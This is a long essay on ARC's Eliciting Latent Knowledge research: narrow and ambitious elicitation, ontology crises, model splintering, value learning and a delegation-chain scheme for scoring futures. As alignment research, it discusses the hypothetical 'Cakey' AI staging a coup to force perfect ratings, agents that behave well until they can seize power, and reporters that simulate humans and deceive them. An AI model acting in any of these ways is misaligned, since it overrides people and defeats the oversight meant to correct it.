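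In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) asks how much of the normal process of sight, which involves light, the retina, the optic nerve and the brain, is essential to seeing. *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception* summarizes his view: an experience counts as perception only if it depends on the scene in the appropriate way, so that a different scene would have produced a different experience. By that standard, an artificial eye might let someone see even though part of the usual process is missing.

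We can also ask whether Bob would have said "Lyon" if his teachers had taught him that Lyon was the capital of France. If a machine works out his answer without using his schooling, he would still have said "Paris", so "because he learned it in school" is false. But suppose he has a memory implant that stores what his teachers told him and plays it back on request. He would then have said "Lyon", and it is much less clear that the explanation is wrong, even though a machine now does what his neurons used to do. Questions about reasons can therefore have borderline cases too, and requiring experience to depend on the scene in an "appropriate" way leaves open much of what ARC leaves open with "normal".

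What people regard as typical or normal also often affects what they call a cause. When a house burns down, they usually blame the dropped match and not the oxygen in the air, though the fire needed both. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) draws on findings about this effect from psychology and experimental philosophy. It offers a formal theory in which causation comes in degrees, using an ordering of how normal different situations are. It leaves philosophers and psychologists to debate which considerations do, and should, affect judgments about causes.

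This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify "the normal reason" from the physical facts alone. In a theater where stagehands swap identical chairs at every interval, a replaced chair has an ordinary history. ARC's test partly avoids the problem because the reporter does not have to rank causes by importance. It only has to report whether the story people already believe is true. "Nobody has moved this chair since 7:05" is true or false whatever anyone thinks is normal for chairs. Looser stories are still vague. If somebody tightened one screw, "nothing has happened to it" is strictly false but hardly a deception worth catching, and no sharp line separates tightening one screw from replacing the chair piece by piece. ARC does not try to draw one, and judges counterexamples case by case, as it does when deciding what a model knows.

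A more practical difficulty is deciding which part of the history has to be normal. In the 2022 discussion, a commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that a new cancer drug cannot cure anyone "for the normal reason", since no earlier drug has done so. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but need not be healthy for the normal reason. The cure can be new, as long as the patient looks healthy on camera because they are healthy.

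The vault has the same problem. If no training case includes an attempted theft, then a clever new defense against a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to be safe, and a test that looked at the whole history might flag it just as it would flag tampering. ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. With or without a thief, both normally give good readings because the diamond is safe, so one could look for the latest event that led to both readings. The test would then check that the steps from that event to the sensors are ordinary, but allow the event itself to have a new cause. Christiano was more confident that the research was worth pursuing than that this strategy would work.

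Allowing anything new before that event would work for the vault and the cancer patient, but not for every example. A strawberry made from scratch reflects light into the camera in an ordinary way, and so does the replacement chair. How these objects got there is unusual, but that is the part of the history that the cancer patient is happy to have changed. The camera image doesn't determine which part matters, so people have to decide that based on what they want, and then ask about it.

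## What ambitious elicitation would add

With narrow elicitation, people have to work out what matters to them and ask about it. A more ambitious method would do some of that work for them. Researchers have wanted several different things from such a method, and a reporter could provide one without the others.

| Demand | Example question | What would make an answer correct | What would settle it |
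|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings on border cases | "A thief cut the diamond in two and took one half. Is the diamond in the vault?" | It extends the word "diamond" to this case in the best way | A decision about the word, after some reflection |
| Explanations of concepts people lack | "Why did lightning reverse our compass?", from a sailor in 1700 | It gives the real cause, and the sailor comes to understand it | More facts, and time to learn them |
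| Warnings of hidden influence | "Did anything change my mind today that I would reject if I understood it?" | Something did change the person's mind, and the person would reject it | Facts about the cause, then reflection |
| Judgments of value | "How good are the consequences of this plan?" | Philosophers disagree: perhaps a moral fact, perhaps what people would conclude after enough thought | Mostly reflection, though facts help |
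| A full account | "What do you know about this plan that we don't?" | It is true and leaves out nothing the model knows | More facts |

The owner and an insurer could agree on everything that happened to the cut diamond and still disagree about whether it is in the vault. The reporter might correctly predict that a court would side with the insurer. That forecast could be a narrow answer, since the court either will or won't side with the insurer, but the owner may think the court got it wrong. Ramana Kumar raised unsettled questions of this kind, and the Alignment Research Center told him it was not trying to solve cases where people need to deliberate further.

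Nobody could have given the sailor a good answer in familiar terms, because nobody in 1700 knew that electric currents produce magnetic fields. Someone would have had to teach the sailor about currents and fields first. The teacher could then have checked the lesson by asking the sailor what a compass would do beside a wire carrying a current. This makes explanations easier to test than rulings, and researchers have run experiments of this kind with a chess program's concepts. But some of a powerful model's concepts might take longer to learn than the owner has to decide on a plan.

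A warning of hidden influence is partly factual. Suppose someone buys a car after watching an advertisement with soothing music. Whether the music led to the purchase is a question of cause and effect. It is harder to say whether the buyer would object to the influence, since that may depend on how someone explains it. The buyer may not mind hearing "the music relaxed you" but may mind hearing "the company tried a thousand tunes to find one that people like you can't resist", and both could be true. In that case, there is no single answer to whether the buyer would object after understanding the influence.

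ARC's report puts "How good are the consequences of action A?" far outside the narrow problem. Two people can agree on everything a plan will cause and still disagree about whether to carry it out. Sometimes they may not know how to start judging the plan. For example, ARC thinks people might need concepts they don't yet have to judge whether an alien form of life matters morally, so they would need an explanation first.

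A full account would not make the other demands unnecessary. Developers can already print every number that a network computes, which is a full account in one sense, but nobody could use it. A usable account has to leave out almost everything and keep what matters to the reader, and choosing what matters is a value judgment.

People want a full account because they can only ask about things that occur to them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). An AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. If the person instead sees news pictures of mass graves from some worlds and ranks those worlds low, the AI may learn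 that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. A narrow reporter would reveal the genocide if asked. A standard list of questions could cover this case, but not a harm that nobody has thought of.

### When an agent changes its model of the world

Research on these demands began with the goals of AI systems rather than their answers to questions. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc asked what should happen to an agent's goal when the agent adopts a better model of the world. ARC knows of no earlier account of ontology identification, the problem of translating between an AI's concepts and a human's so that the AI can use human goals.

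Suppose a programmer gives an agent a model based on classical physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which in this model depends on how atoms move. The programmer writes the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state in the model according to how desirable it is. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new model may not include atoms, but the utility function only covers states of the old model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal into the new model.

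The programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor reports, since these keep the same form when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent might manipulate the signals, which is much the same reason a good-looking video doesn't satisfy the SmartVault's owner.

De Blanc's proposal is to translate states of the new model back into states of the old one. Let *U*(*t*) be the utility of an old state *t*, and let φ(*t* | *s*) be the probability that the translation assigns to *t* when the agent is in the new state *s*. The utility of the new state is then

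*U*′(*s*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> φ(*t* | *s*) *U*(*t*).

De Blanc finds φ using only the two models' behavior, ignoring any labels on their states. A second map, ψ, translates old states into new ones. If both maps are good, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A program adjusts φ and ψ to minimize the total difference between the predictions.

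De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose utility function values only the right-hand end. Its observations show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then gets a corrected model, in which the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) therefore become (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

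The result is less reassuring if we change the goal. Suppose the programmer had wanted the agent to stand on the second of the four squares. The old utilities would be (0, 1, 0, 0), and the same translation would turn them into roughly (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). The new middle square is a border case, and it gets half the value of the second square solely because of the layout of the two corridors. If the programmer chose the second square because it was under a lamp, the middle square might deserve full value or none, and the agent could not tell which from either model.

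De Blanc presented the method as a starting point, not a solution. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. ARC believes that in the worst case the method would fail in much the same way as ARC's own proposals. De Blanc also pointed out that people go through ontological crises, and suggested studying how they reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

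ARC changed the problem by considering a model trained to make predictions rather than an agent that revises its concepts over time, though it regards this mostly as a difference of framing. It also set aside an aim of many earlier researchers, who wanted a translation robust enough to judge complicated actions that push the world into unfamiliar states.

### What human values are about

Wentworth's pointers problem starts with a person, imagined as an ideal reasoner whose model of the world contains many variables. Most are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. A stranger's happiness is latent, and so are trees, since eyes detect only light. Let *X* stand for all the variables and *u*(*X*) for how good the person considers the world to be. The person wants *u*(*X*) to be high, but can only choose actions that maximize its expected value. If an AI tricks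 someone into thinking a missing friend is living happily abroad, their estimate of *u*(*X*) goes up, but nothing they care about has improved.

The problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in the AI's model of it corresponds to the variables in the person's model. Wentworth thinks this is possible for trees. The same pattern occurs in many trees, and an alien with very different concepts could notice that examining one tree helps to predict others. Ghosts are harder because someone may care whether ghosts are happy, and not just whether they seem happy, but ghosts don't exist, so the AI can't make them happy.

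According to *The Pointers Problem*, an AI that tries to help such a person may make wrong predictions if it uses the person's model, but the things the person values may not appear in a better one. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions would not avoid this problem, because they may be unable to foresee an action's effects or even represent the action in their model. Someone who lived before modern science, for example, would have had no concept of genetic engineering. Watching the person's behavior won't help much either, because people can care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, and their behavior wouldn't show how much they care.

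ARC regards the pointers problem as essentially the same as ontology identification, but the ghost example shows why pursuing a goal can demand more than answering a question. A reporter has done its job once it honestly answers that there are no ghosts, but a system that acts on the person's behalf has to decide what they would want instead. They might mainly care about the dead, or about the comfort of people who grieve. They may never have thought about it, so a complete list of facts about ghosts would not be enough to determine what the system should do.

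### When one concept becomes several

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, studied what he calls model splintering, which happens when a better model splits a familiar concept into several. "Honor", for example, once seemed like a single thing to many people but has since split into several more specific ideas. Someone who valued honor now has to decide which of those ideas to value.

Armstrong describes this formally. A refined model distinguishes situations that the old model treated as the same. Let *q*(*e*) be the old situation that corresponds to a refined situation *e*, and let *R* be the reward in the old model. A new reward *R*\* fits the old one if

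*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*))

for every refined situation that the old model covered. Many different rewards may pass this test, because it leaves open what happens in situations the old model did not cover. The old reward has splintered if several natural candidates disagree there.

His main illustration is a sorting task in which every red object is a smooth cube and every blue object is a furry egg. An AI assigned to count red objects could count cubes or smooth objects instead and get the same total. But a furry red cube belongs in the count of red objects and not in the count of smooth ones. Even one such cube among a billion ordinary cubes and a trillion eggs makes the rewards for the two counts differ. The AI may know everything about this cube and still not know whether to count it.

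The supervisor might be able to say that only color matters. In that case they had a preference but hadn't stated it in enough detail, and the AI only needs to ask. But the supervisor may never have had a view. Asking will not be enough then, because somebody has to work out how to extend the old preference. Armstrong treats these as different problems, and he suggests that an AI should request feedback or act more cautiously when it notices its reward splintering. A reporter could do something similar by answering "your words don't settle this". That would be less ambitious than deciding the question, but often more useful than a confident "yes" or "no".

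ARC describes model splintering as in some sense the "other half" of ontology identification. Armstrong assumes the AI already has a partial translation between the two models that works in ordinary cases, and asks how to extend it. ARC tries to get that partial translation and deliberately leaves the extension aside. Solving Armstrong's half would therefore not make the SmartVault's reporter honest about an ordinary theft.

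### Learning goals and reporting facts

Christiano had already used "ambitious" and "narrow" for a different distinction. His 2015 essay, now available on Arbital as *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, is about building an AI that learns what someone wants and helps them get it. At the ambitious extreme, the AI learns preferences about the very distant future. It could keep pursuing its user's goals if the user died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. At the narrow extreme, it learns what the user is trying to do now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes the user would recognize, but it does not replace the user's short-term goals with wildly different ones.

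The distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning does not match the one between narrow and ambitious elicitation. A question about an everyday goal, such as "Will Tuesday inconvenience anyone?", may have no clear answer if a colleague would have to skip a coffee break. "Will the diamond still be on its pedestal in a thousand years?" is about the distant future, but everyone understands what a "yes" would mean. Answering it honestly is therefore part of narrow elicitation, even though a system that planned for the next thousand years on its user's behalf would be doing ambitious value learning.

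Christiano found the ambitious approach appealing in theory but very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about balancing their own welfare against other people's, and he doubted that there is always a single thing they "really want". The system would also have to take positions on which creatures matter and on population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different people or different numbers of people. He thought it unclear how anyone would solve this even with unlimited computing power, which suggests the obstacle is not mainly a lack of facts.

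The narrow approach has a weakness too. A clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than any human, and people will eventually want to use them. But Christiano argued that narrow learning can do more than it first appears. People have fairly clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding the world better. A system could pursue these with all its ingenuity while its users decided what to do with the resources. It could also help them avoid errors as they deliberated, because such errors go against what they are trying to do at that moment. And people with good AI assistants might be able to make very sophisticated plans themselves.

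When the essay later reappeared in a series on value learning, a commenter doubted that intermediate goals are so easy to separate from final ones. The commenter asked how a system in an unfamiliar situation could weigh one resource against another without a rough idea of what people would eventually use them for. A defender of the narrow approach replied that the system would learn a little about people's deeper values, for example that they don't want to die, but not enough to maximize those values directly. The reply is sensible, but it means that narrow value learning would need some of what the ambitious kind tries to provide. ARC's proposal for indirect normativity also relies on people to work out their values later.

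### Extracting human values from a predictor

An ambitious method that worked well enough might supply an AI's goal. In April 2022, Sam Marks sketched a three-step plan for this on LessWrong. Developers would first train an extremely good predictor and elicit what it knows about what humans really want. They would then turn that knowledge into a utility function. Finally, they would use the function as the goal of another AI, trained by reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to act in ways that earn reward.

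The plan is attractive because predictions are comparatively easy to train. Developers can compare a forecast with what happened and reward accuracy, but they cannot check a description of human values in the same way. A powerful AI would also presumably need to understand human values to predict what people do. Teaching it values separately would leave it with two copies, one in its goal and one in its model of the world. The plan would instead use the copy in its model of the world, which training produces anyway.

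Marks acknowledges that this copy may not exist. People might act on short-term rules of thumb and have no coherent values for a predictor to find. Or they might have values that nobody could infer from their behavior without detailed knowledge of their brains, and a predictor might never need that knowledge. Even if the copy exists, Marks thinks only a wildly optimistic person would expect to extract something so complex and vaguely defined.

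It is also unclear what would make an answer to "What do humans really want?" correct, and people contradict themselves even in familiar cases. A reporter trained on their answers might be a human simulator, and nobody can yet say in general what a direct translator should answer instead.

A commenter found another problem in the last step. In the video game CoinRun, developers rewarded an agent for getting a coin, but the agent learned to run to the end of the level. An AI trained with a perfect utility function could also learn the wrong goal. Marks accepted the point and clarified that the post was only about outer alignment, the choice of a safe objective. Continued training might correct the agent's mistakes, but the commenter warned that a misaligned agent could behave well until it had a chance to take over.

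Marks did not expect the full plan to work, but thought partial success could be useful. People may get closer to the plan's result as a reporter becomes able to answer more questions honestly and as people get better at turning its answers into something like a utility function.

### What the rest of the scheme has to do

Someone answering the LessWrong question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* made a related argument about the design of a whole alignment scheme. They described elicitation as one part of getting good human feedback, and argued that the more ambitious it is, the simpler the rest of the scheme can be. For instance, a method might count a fact as reported only when the person has correctly understood it. That would be hard to achieve, but developers could then rely on something as simple as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce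 outputs that people rate highly.

Christiano's answer in the same discussion is compatible with this. ARC hopes to train AI systems based on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If people already knew everything the systems knew, this would just be RLHF, and elicitation would be unnecessary.

If the reporter gives only narrow answers, people still have to think of the right questions and decide border cases themselves. The rest of the scheme must also protect them from influences they would not recognize and provide a way to choose between plans whose distant effects they cannot evaluate. Good explanations and warnings from the reporter would make these tasks easier, though people would still have to judge the outcomes. If the reporter also gave reliable judgments of value, developers might only need to search for the plan with the highest score.

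But a thorough search would also find any plan that the reporter mistakenly gave a high score, much as the SmartVault's search finds plans that fool the camera. So the simplest scheme requires the most accurate elicitation on the questions where people are least able to check the answers. A scheme that relies on narrow answers has more parts that could fail, but people can at least say what a correct answer would look like.

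Christiano also has a reason to leave value judgments to people that is separate from the difficulty of eliciting those judgments. In the discussion about *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, someone worried about an AI that satisfies desires people wish they didn't have, or that helps those who want to hurt others to get ahead. Christiano replied that he would be happy if AI gave people the time and safety to figure out what they want, and kept their options open in the meantime. He wanted people to choose when and how AI takes part in that process, rather than being forced by competition. Every proposal he had seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation with AI seemed really bad to him.

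## The argument that narrow answers are enough

If people are to work out for themselves what they value, they have to survive, stay free and have time to think. ARC argues that an AI could secure this for them if it honestly answered the plain questions that narrow elicitation covers. The argument has four premises:

1. A capable AI can keep people safe and gain flexible influence for them, meaning money, materials, knowledge and other resources that are useful for many different goals.
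2. People can leave hard questions about what they want to their future selves, who will have had time to become wiser.
3. Whether people are safe is a question they already understand, and the answer is clear to anyone who knows what happened.
4. In a future that is going well, the answer stays clear. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, and they can reject the plan without settling the unclear case.

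If all four hold, people never need a reporter that can rule on border cases, teach new concepts or judge values.

ARC compares protecting people to protecting the diamond in the SmartVault. The diamond is worth guarding even if its owner has not decided whether to sell it, wear it or leave it to a museum. Many threats to people also raise simple questions, even when the technology is exotic. In one of ARC's examples, AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania that nobody else understands, and it might be making tiny drones that will try to kill everyone. People could ask whether the factory's products will kill them without understanding the engineering.

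ARC thinks there is "a good chance" that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely, but it does not give a number. To show why it might be enough, ARC sketches how plain answers could be turned into a goal for an AI. It does not present the sketch as precise, or even as necessarily desirable.

### Choosing who decides

Because a narrow reporter's answers don't show how good a plan's consequences are, ARC turns to indirect normativity. The forum topic page *Indirect normativity* describes this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. In ARC's version, people choose who should decide, the people they choose then choose who should decide after them, and the last member of this delegation chain judges the outcomes.

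Suppose the AI that looks after Nora's house is considering three plans tonight. The predictor forecasts tomorrow's video for each plan. Nora questions the reporter about the woman she sees in each video, and that woman scores the plan.

| Plan | What the video shows | What the reporter answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | Nora at breakfast | She slept at home and has eaten | 10 |
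| Leave the door open | Nora in the kitchen | She is unhurt, but a burglar took the food and she has not eaten | 6 |
| Let an impostor in | Nora at breakfast, smiling | The woman is not Nora, who is locked in the cellar | 0 |

Judged on the video alone, the impostor would do as well as the real Nora who has had breakfast. The reporter's answers let Nora tell them apart, and she chooses the woman who slept at home. She looks at what happened to each woman overnight and decides whose judgment she would rather rely on, without having to estimate how a locked door will affect the world in a hundred years.

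Call tonight's Nora *H*<sub>0</sub> and the woman she chose *H*<sub>1</sub>. The AI now predicts whom *H*<sub>1</sub> would choose if she could question the reporter about everyone in the possible futures under consideration. That person is *H*<sub>2</sub>, and the process continues. If *s*<sub>*t*</sub>(*h*) is the score that *H*<sub>*t*</sub> would give to a possible delegate *h*, then

*H*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = the person *h* with the highest *s*<sub>*t*</sub>(*h*).

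After many steps, the AI predicts how much the last person in the chain would like the result of each action it could take today, and takes the action whose result this person would like best.

The chain lets Nora have preferences about things she does not yet understand. She may have no idea whether a strange chemical process on a distant moon is a form of life that deserves protection, but she can tell whether tomorrow's Nora has eaten, slept and had a chance to read. If each Nora chooses a slightly better-informed successor, a much later one may understand the moon well enough to judge. By default, a person delegates to their near-future self, but they may choose somebody else, for example if they are about to die or think another person is wiser. AI assistants could help by debating which candidate to trust, with each side supporting its predictions by questioning the reporter.

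This simple version assumes that every plan has one certain result. In reality, Nora has to choose between probability distributions over possible successors. ARC suggests choosing each new distribution to get the highest expected score from a random member of the previous one. But the scores may be on different scales. If one possible Nora scores out of 10 and another out of 1,000, a plain average lets the second dominate. ARC thinks such problems can be solved, though not easily.

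Nora may also wish in hindsight that the AI had acted differently. Suppose the AI does not go shopping on Monday, so there is no food in the house on Tuesday. By then, Nora can choose only among futures in which she is hungry on Wednesday, but she would really have wanted the AI to shop on Monday. ARC wants the AI to take such regrets into account when it chooses what to do today, which makes the calculation much more complicated.

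The AI would also have to answer conditional questions, such as what Nora would say next week if the AI took one action now and another on Thursday. ARC is unsure whether this is a reasonable demand, and finds it plausible only because any system that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

### The cake-making AI

The chain is part of a larger plan, which ARC illustrates with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake delicious cakes. An AI called Cakey bakes cakes, and people score them from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever.

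ARC hopes to get the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have gained without training an AI that cares only about cake scores. The plan has four steps:

1. Search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants bake cakes as delicious as Cakey's. This combines imitative generalization, which looks for knowledge that people can use instead of training a model to do the task directly, with amplification, which uses AI assistants to extend what a person can do.
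2. Solve ELK. The most useful instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation", so people need a way to translate from the simulation to concepts such as "people" and "alive".
3. Write a procedure that the assisted person can use to score predicted futures. It should favor keeping people safe, preserving their options and eventually letting future people decide what to aim for. The delegation chain is ARC's more detailed idea of how this could work.
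4. Train a reward model to reproduce these scores, and use it to train a new AI, which ARC calls Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey.

A future in which Cakey has taken over might contain magnificent cakes and perfect ratings. But the scorer could ask whether anyone had forced people to give those ratings, and an honest "yes" to that narrow question would be enough reason to lower the future's score. ARC believes the scorer would need only very mundane, unambiguous facts like this. Nothing in the plan depends on cakes, so ARC thinks the same procedure could replace any other reward based on an action's consequences.

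ARC calls these ideas rough and sees many possible problems in every step, but it thinks ELK contains much of the difficulty. Friedl and colleagues proved that no feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behavior can guarantee success at ELK. Their theorem doesn't weaken the claim that narrow answers would be enough if people had them, but it means that anyone who wants a guarantee has to use something besides behavior, such as the model's internal computation.

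A perfect set of scores would still solve only outer alignment. Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey might earn high scores throughout its training because it was waiting for a chance to seize power. ARC expects similar techniques to help with this problem, since in both cases developers need training to favor an honest model over another that does equally well on the training data. But this is a further hope about ELK research that the four premises do not establish. The premises give more support to the claim that narrow answers could supply a safe objective than to the claim that they are enough for safe deployment.

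### What ARC takes for granted

ARC lists four assumptions that the delegation proposal needs:

- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good, and meanwhile do the basics according to present moral views. Doing those basics is compatible with gaining resources.
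- The AI can reason about what people want, and what future people will say, at a level at least as complex as ARC's own reasoning about the proposal.
- The people who take part are basically reasonable and can also follow reasoning of that complexity.

The assumptions about safety and waiting are close to an idea in Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. For example, if the unaligned AI buys land for solar power, people's own AI systems can buy land too, and the owners can decide later how to use the electricity.

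Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, thought strategy-stealing was more a goal to work toward than an assumption. Christiano told Dai that he had imagined assuming it for the sake of argument, so that he might defend an alignment scheme by saying that it leads to an acceptable outcome if strategy-stealing works. He had written the post because he needed the assumption for another argument and wanted to work out exactly what it was. ARC's delegation proposal uses the idea in much the same way. It could show that narrow answers are enough if AI can safely gain influence for people, but it would not show that AI can do this.

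Dai also saw a conflict between respecting people's short-term preferences and staying competitive over the long term. An AI that defers to its user may also defer to the user's mistakes. If an unaligned rival has a strategy too subtle for the user to understand, the user may never let their own AI copy it. Christiano replied that he meant preferences closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company". The AI could then use everything it knew to choose the method. Even if it understood nothing about the user's deeper values, it could look for a strategy that would help with many different long-term goals.

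This is a good answer to the worry about subtle strategies, provided that people can tell whether they are still in control. It is less helpful if the AI protects people's options but they then misuse their influence. Christiano himself worried that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea. Dai added that people may care less about the distant future than they would after more thought, which could give an unaligned AI with longer-term goals an advantage. Christiano thought this advantage would probably arise only once, but Dai pointed out that people could still lose much of the future's potential value.

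### Trusting a future self

The delegation chain also depends on each person having good reason to trust the next, even though tonight's Nora and tomorrow's Nora are the same woman. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which examines the problems faced by agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats such an agent's future self as another part of its environment. The agent therefore needs reasons to trust that self, as it would with an assistant or a successor. Nora's reasons are that one day changes her very little and that she can ask what happened during it.

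*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives a more formal result: it is rational for a principal to trust another agent with any decision at all only if their values are nearly the same. That holds even for transparent agents that reason ideally about probabilities. The result concerns AI delegates, and Nora needs only the best successor available, not one she would trust with everything. But the last person in the chain judges the whole far future for her, and a small change in values at each step could add up to a large difference by then.

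Small errors matter because the chain has so many steps. With one step a day, a chain that covers thirty years has almost 11,000 steps. If each step had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about two in three. Most mistakes need not be disastrous, because a later person might correct them. But somebody who has come to dislike criticism may choose a successor who dislikes it even more, and then nobody further along will want to look for errors.

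ARC accepts this risk because people already face it. Every day they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they rely on their future selves to choose well. ARC compares this to a bucket brigade, in which people pass buckets of water from hand to hand to a fire. It says it is not at all clear that the process ends somewhere good, but thinks the question is basically the same with or without AI. People can still grow slowly and cautiously, build better tools and take many generations to do so. They can even delegate to a machine if they come to believe it would judge better. If people with all these advantages cannot work out what to do, ARC sees little hope that anyone can.

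In the discussion of strategy-stealing, Christiano similarly allowed that a person's considered judgments might not capture what they really want. For example, the person might become selfish after long reflection and come to oppose what they value now. But he still thought reflection was the best mechanism anyone could hope for, because people could make any better method part of how they reflect.

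The comparison with ordinary life is persuasive when Nora lives from one day to the next, but less so when a computer searches an enormous range of possible Noras for the one she will like best. In ordinary life, nobody shows her a million possible tomorrows, a few of which contain a version of her who is charming and confident but has terrible judgment. ARC recognizes that the candidate a person picks could be unusually likely to choose badly, and says it may be better to delegate to a whole distribution of people. That would reduce the influence of any one strange successor, but it would not help if most of the successors Nora liked shared the same fault.

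ARC thinks the AI only has to keep people safe, gain influence for them and let them use that influence once they have decided what they want. It does not expect the AI to predict in detail what people far along the chain will think. The AI needs little insight to predict that future people will be unhappy if they have lost all power. ARC also argues that an unaligned AI faces a similar problem, because it has to gather resources for future copies of itself, which will gather more for the copies after them. An equally clever aligned AI should be able to reason about a series of people in a similar way, if it also understands what they mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

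If ARC is right, the AI may never work through most of the chain. It will follow a few rules of thumb about safety and power, and the chain mainly explains why those rules make sense. This makes the proposal more practical, but also more dependent on the premise that an AI can keep people safe while it gains influence for them.

### When good changes blur the question

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that ambiguity is a sign that something has gone wrong. Taken literally, this is false. A woman who has moved abroad for a job she loves may miss her family so badly that neither she nor anyone else can say whether she is happy, yet nothing has gone wrong. ARC's claim is more plausible for "alive" than for "happy", because when doctors and families disagree about whether a patient on a ventilator is still alive, something usually has gone badly wrong.

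The claim is most plausible in cases like the man whose brain is partly controlled by machines. If we can't tell whether a person is still there, we should want to know how this happened. But the claim holds in general only if no welcome change could ever make such basic questions unclear.

Brain repair could be such a change. Suppose a man has a disease that slowly destroys his brain. Surgeons replace the dying tissue with small devices, and after each operation he remembers more and goes back to his family. Thirty years later, none of the original tissue is left. People who know every detail of his treatment disagree about whether he survived it or a machine gradually took his place. But he asked for every operation, and he would have died without them.

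An AI that treated every unclear outcome as a failure would have refused some of this treatment because it was unclear what kind of survival would follow, and he would certainly have died. ARC's premise is a reason to reject an unclear future when a clearly good one is available, but it doesn't cover cases where the clear alternatives are all bad.

Copied minds would cause a different problem. If a woman has a computer run a copy of her mind and later dies in an accident while the copy keeps running, her friends may not know whether to mourn. "Is she safe?" would no longer have a clear answer, and if there were a thousand copies, neither would "How many people are safe?" She may have wanted the copies for good reasons, and they may be doing very well.

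The delegation chain is a partial reply. The woman only has to decide whether she would trust the copy to make the next choice, as she might trust a friend, and she can do that without deciding whether it is really her. She could test its memory, see how it treats people and ask the reporter whether anyone had tampered with it. But she might also want to know whether it can feel pain, since she may not trust a delegate that has no idea what suffering is like. Even if she learned every fact about the computer, she might still not know whether the copy can feel pain.

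It also helps that each person in the chain judges only the next short step. People who had lived with partial replacements for years, and had seen how those patients fared, would decide whether a man with an entirely artificial brain is alive, so nobody has to decide that today. They might have better concepts, so a question that is unclear to us could be clear to them. Childhood is somewhat similar. A five-year-old could not say whether a particular adult life would be a good one to grow into, but it is usually clear from day to day whether a child is safe and well.

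This suggests a weaker version of ARC's premise, in which the question has to be clear only to the person who is choosing, and only about the next step. ARC's treatment of the strawberry made from raw matter fits this version, because a person can trace the strawberry's history back through familiar steps to a plant that nobody would dispute. ARC says this mirrors how it hopes to show that human reflection is working as it should. Someone could similarly trace the man's thirty years of treatment and ask of each operation whether he had understood it, had agreed to it, and was well the next day.

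The weaker premise is much easier to believe, but it creates a problem. People further along the chain will ask questions in terms that do not exist yet. The AI has to predict what those people would choose after hearing honest answers, so it has to work out what the honest answers would be, but its reporter learned from people who use today's words. Training a new reporter for each generation would be sensible in practice, but it does not help an AI that has to predict the whole chain now.

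A series of clear steps can also lead to an unclear outcome. The man might be plainly well after each of a hundred operations that each replaced 1 percent of his brain. Since no single step would reveal a problem, people who judged only the next step could go past a point where they would have stopped if they had seen the whole series. They can guard against this by occasionally looking further ahead, but then they have to judge distant and unclear cases again.

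Ambiguity may be most useful as a reason to slow down. People could put off copying minds for a century without becoming much less safe, and their successors could reconsider it with better concepts. This fits ARC's picture of AI systems that mostly wait for people to decide. Delay works less well for the dying man, who cannot wait, and whose family would have to make a hard decision with the concepts they have.

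### Worlds too confusing to judge

Ramana Kumar worried that AI systems might steer toward worlds that people cannot judge. This could happen even if the systems had no desire to confuse anyone. If people reject every plan with a clearly bad result, a thorough search will favor the remaining plans that score well, and some of those may have results too strange for people to judge.

Narrow elicitation by itself does not prevent this. Suppose a plan would leave people's bodies in comfortable rooms while machines do half of their thinking. Nora asks whether the people are alive. Since the right answer is unclear, "yes" is not unambiguously wrong, and ARC would not count it as a failure by the reporter. The plan passes, and Nora never learns that there was reason to worry. Insisting on a clear "yes" would not help her, because she cannot tell a misleading "yes" from a reliable one.

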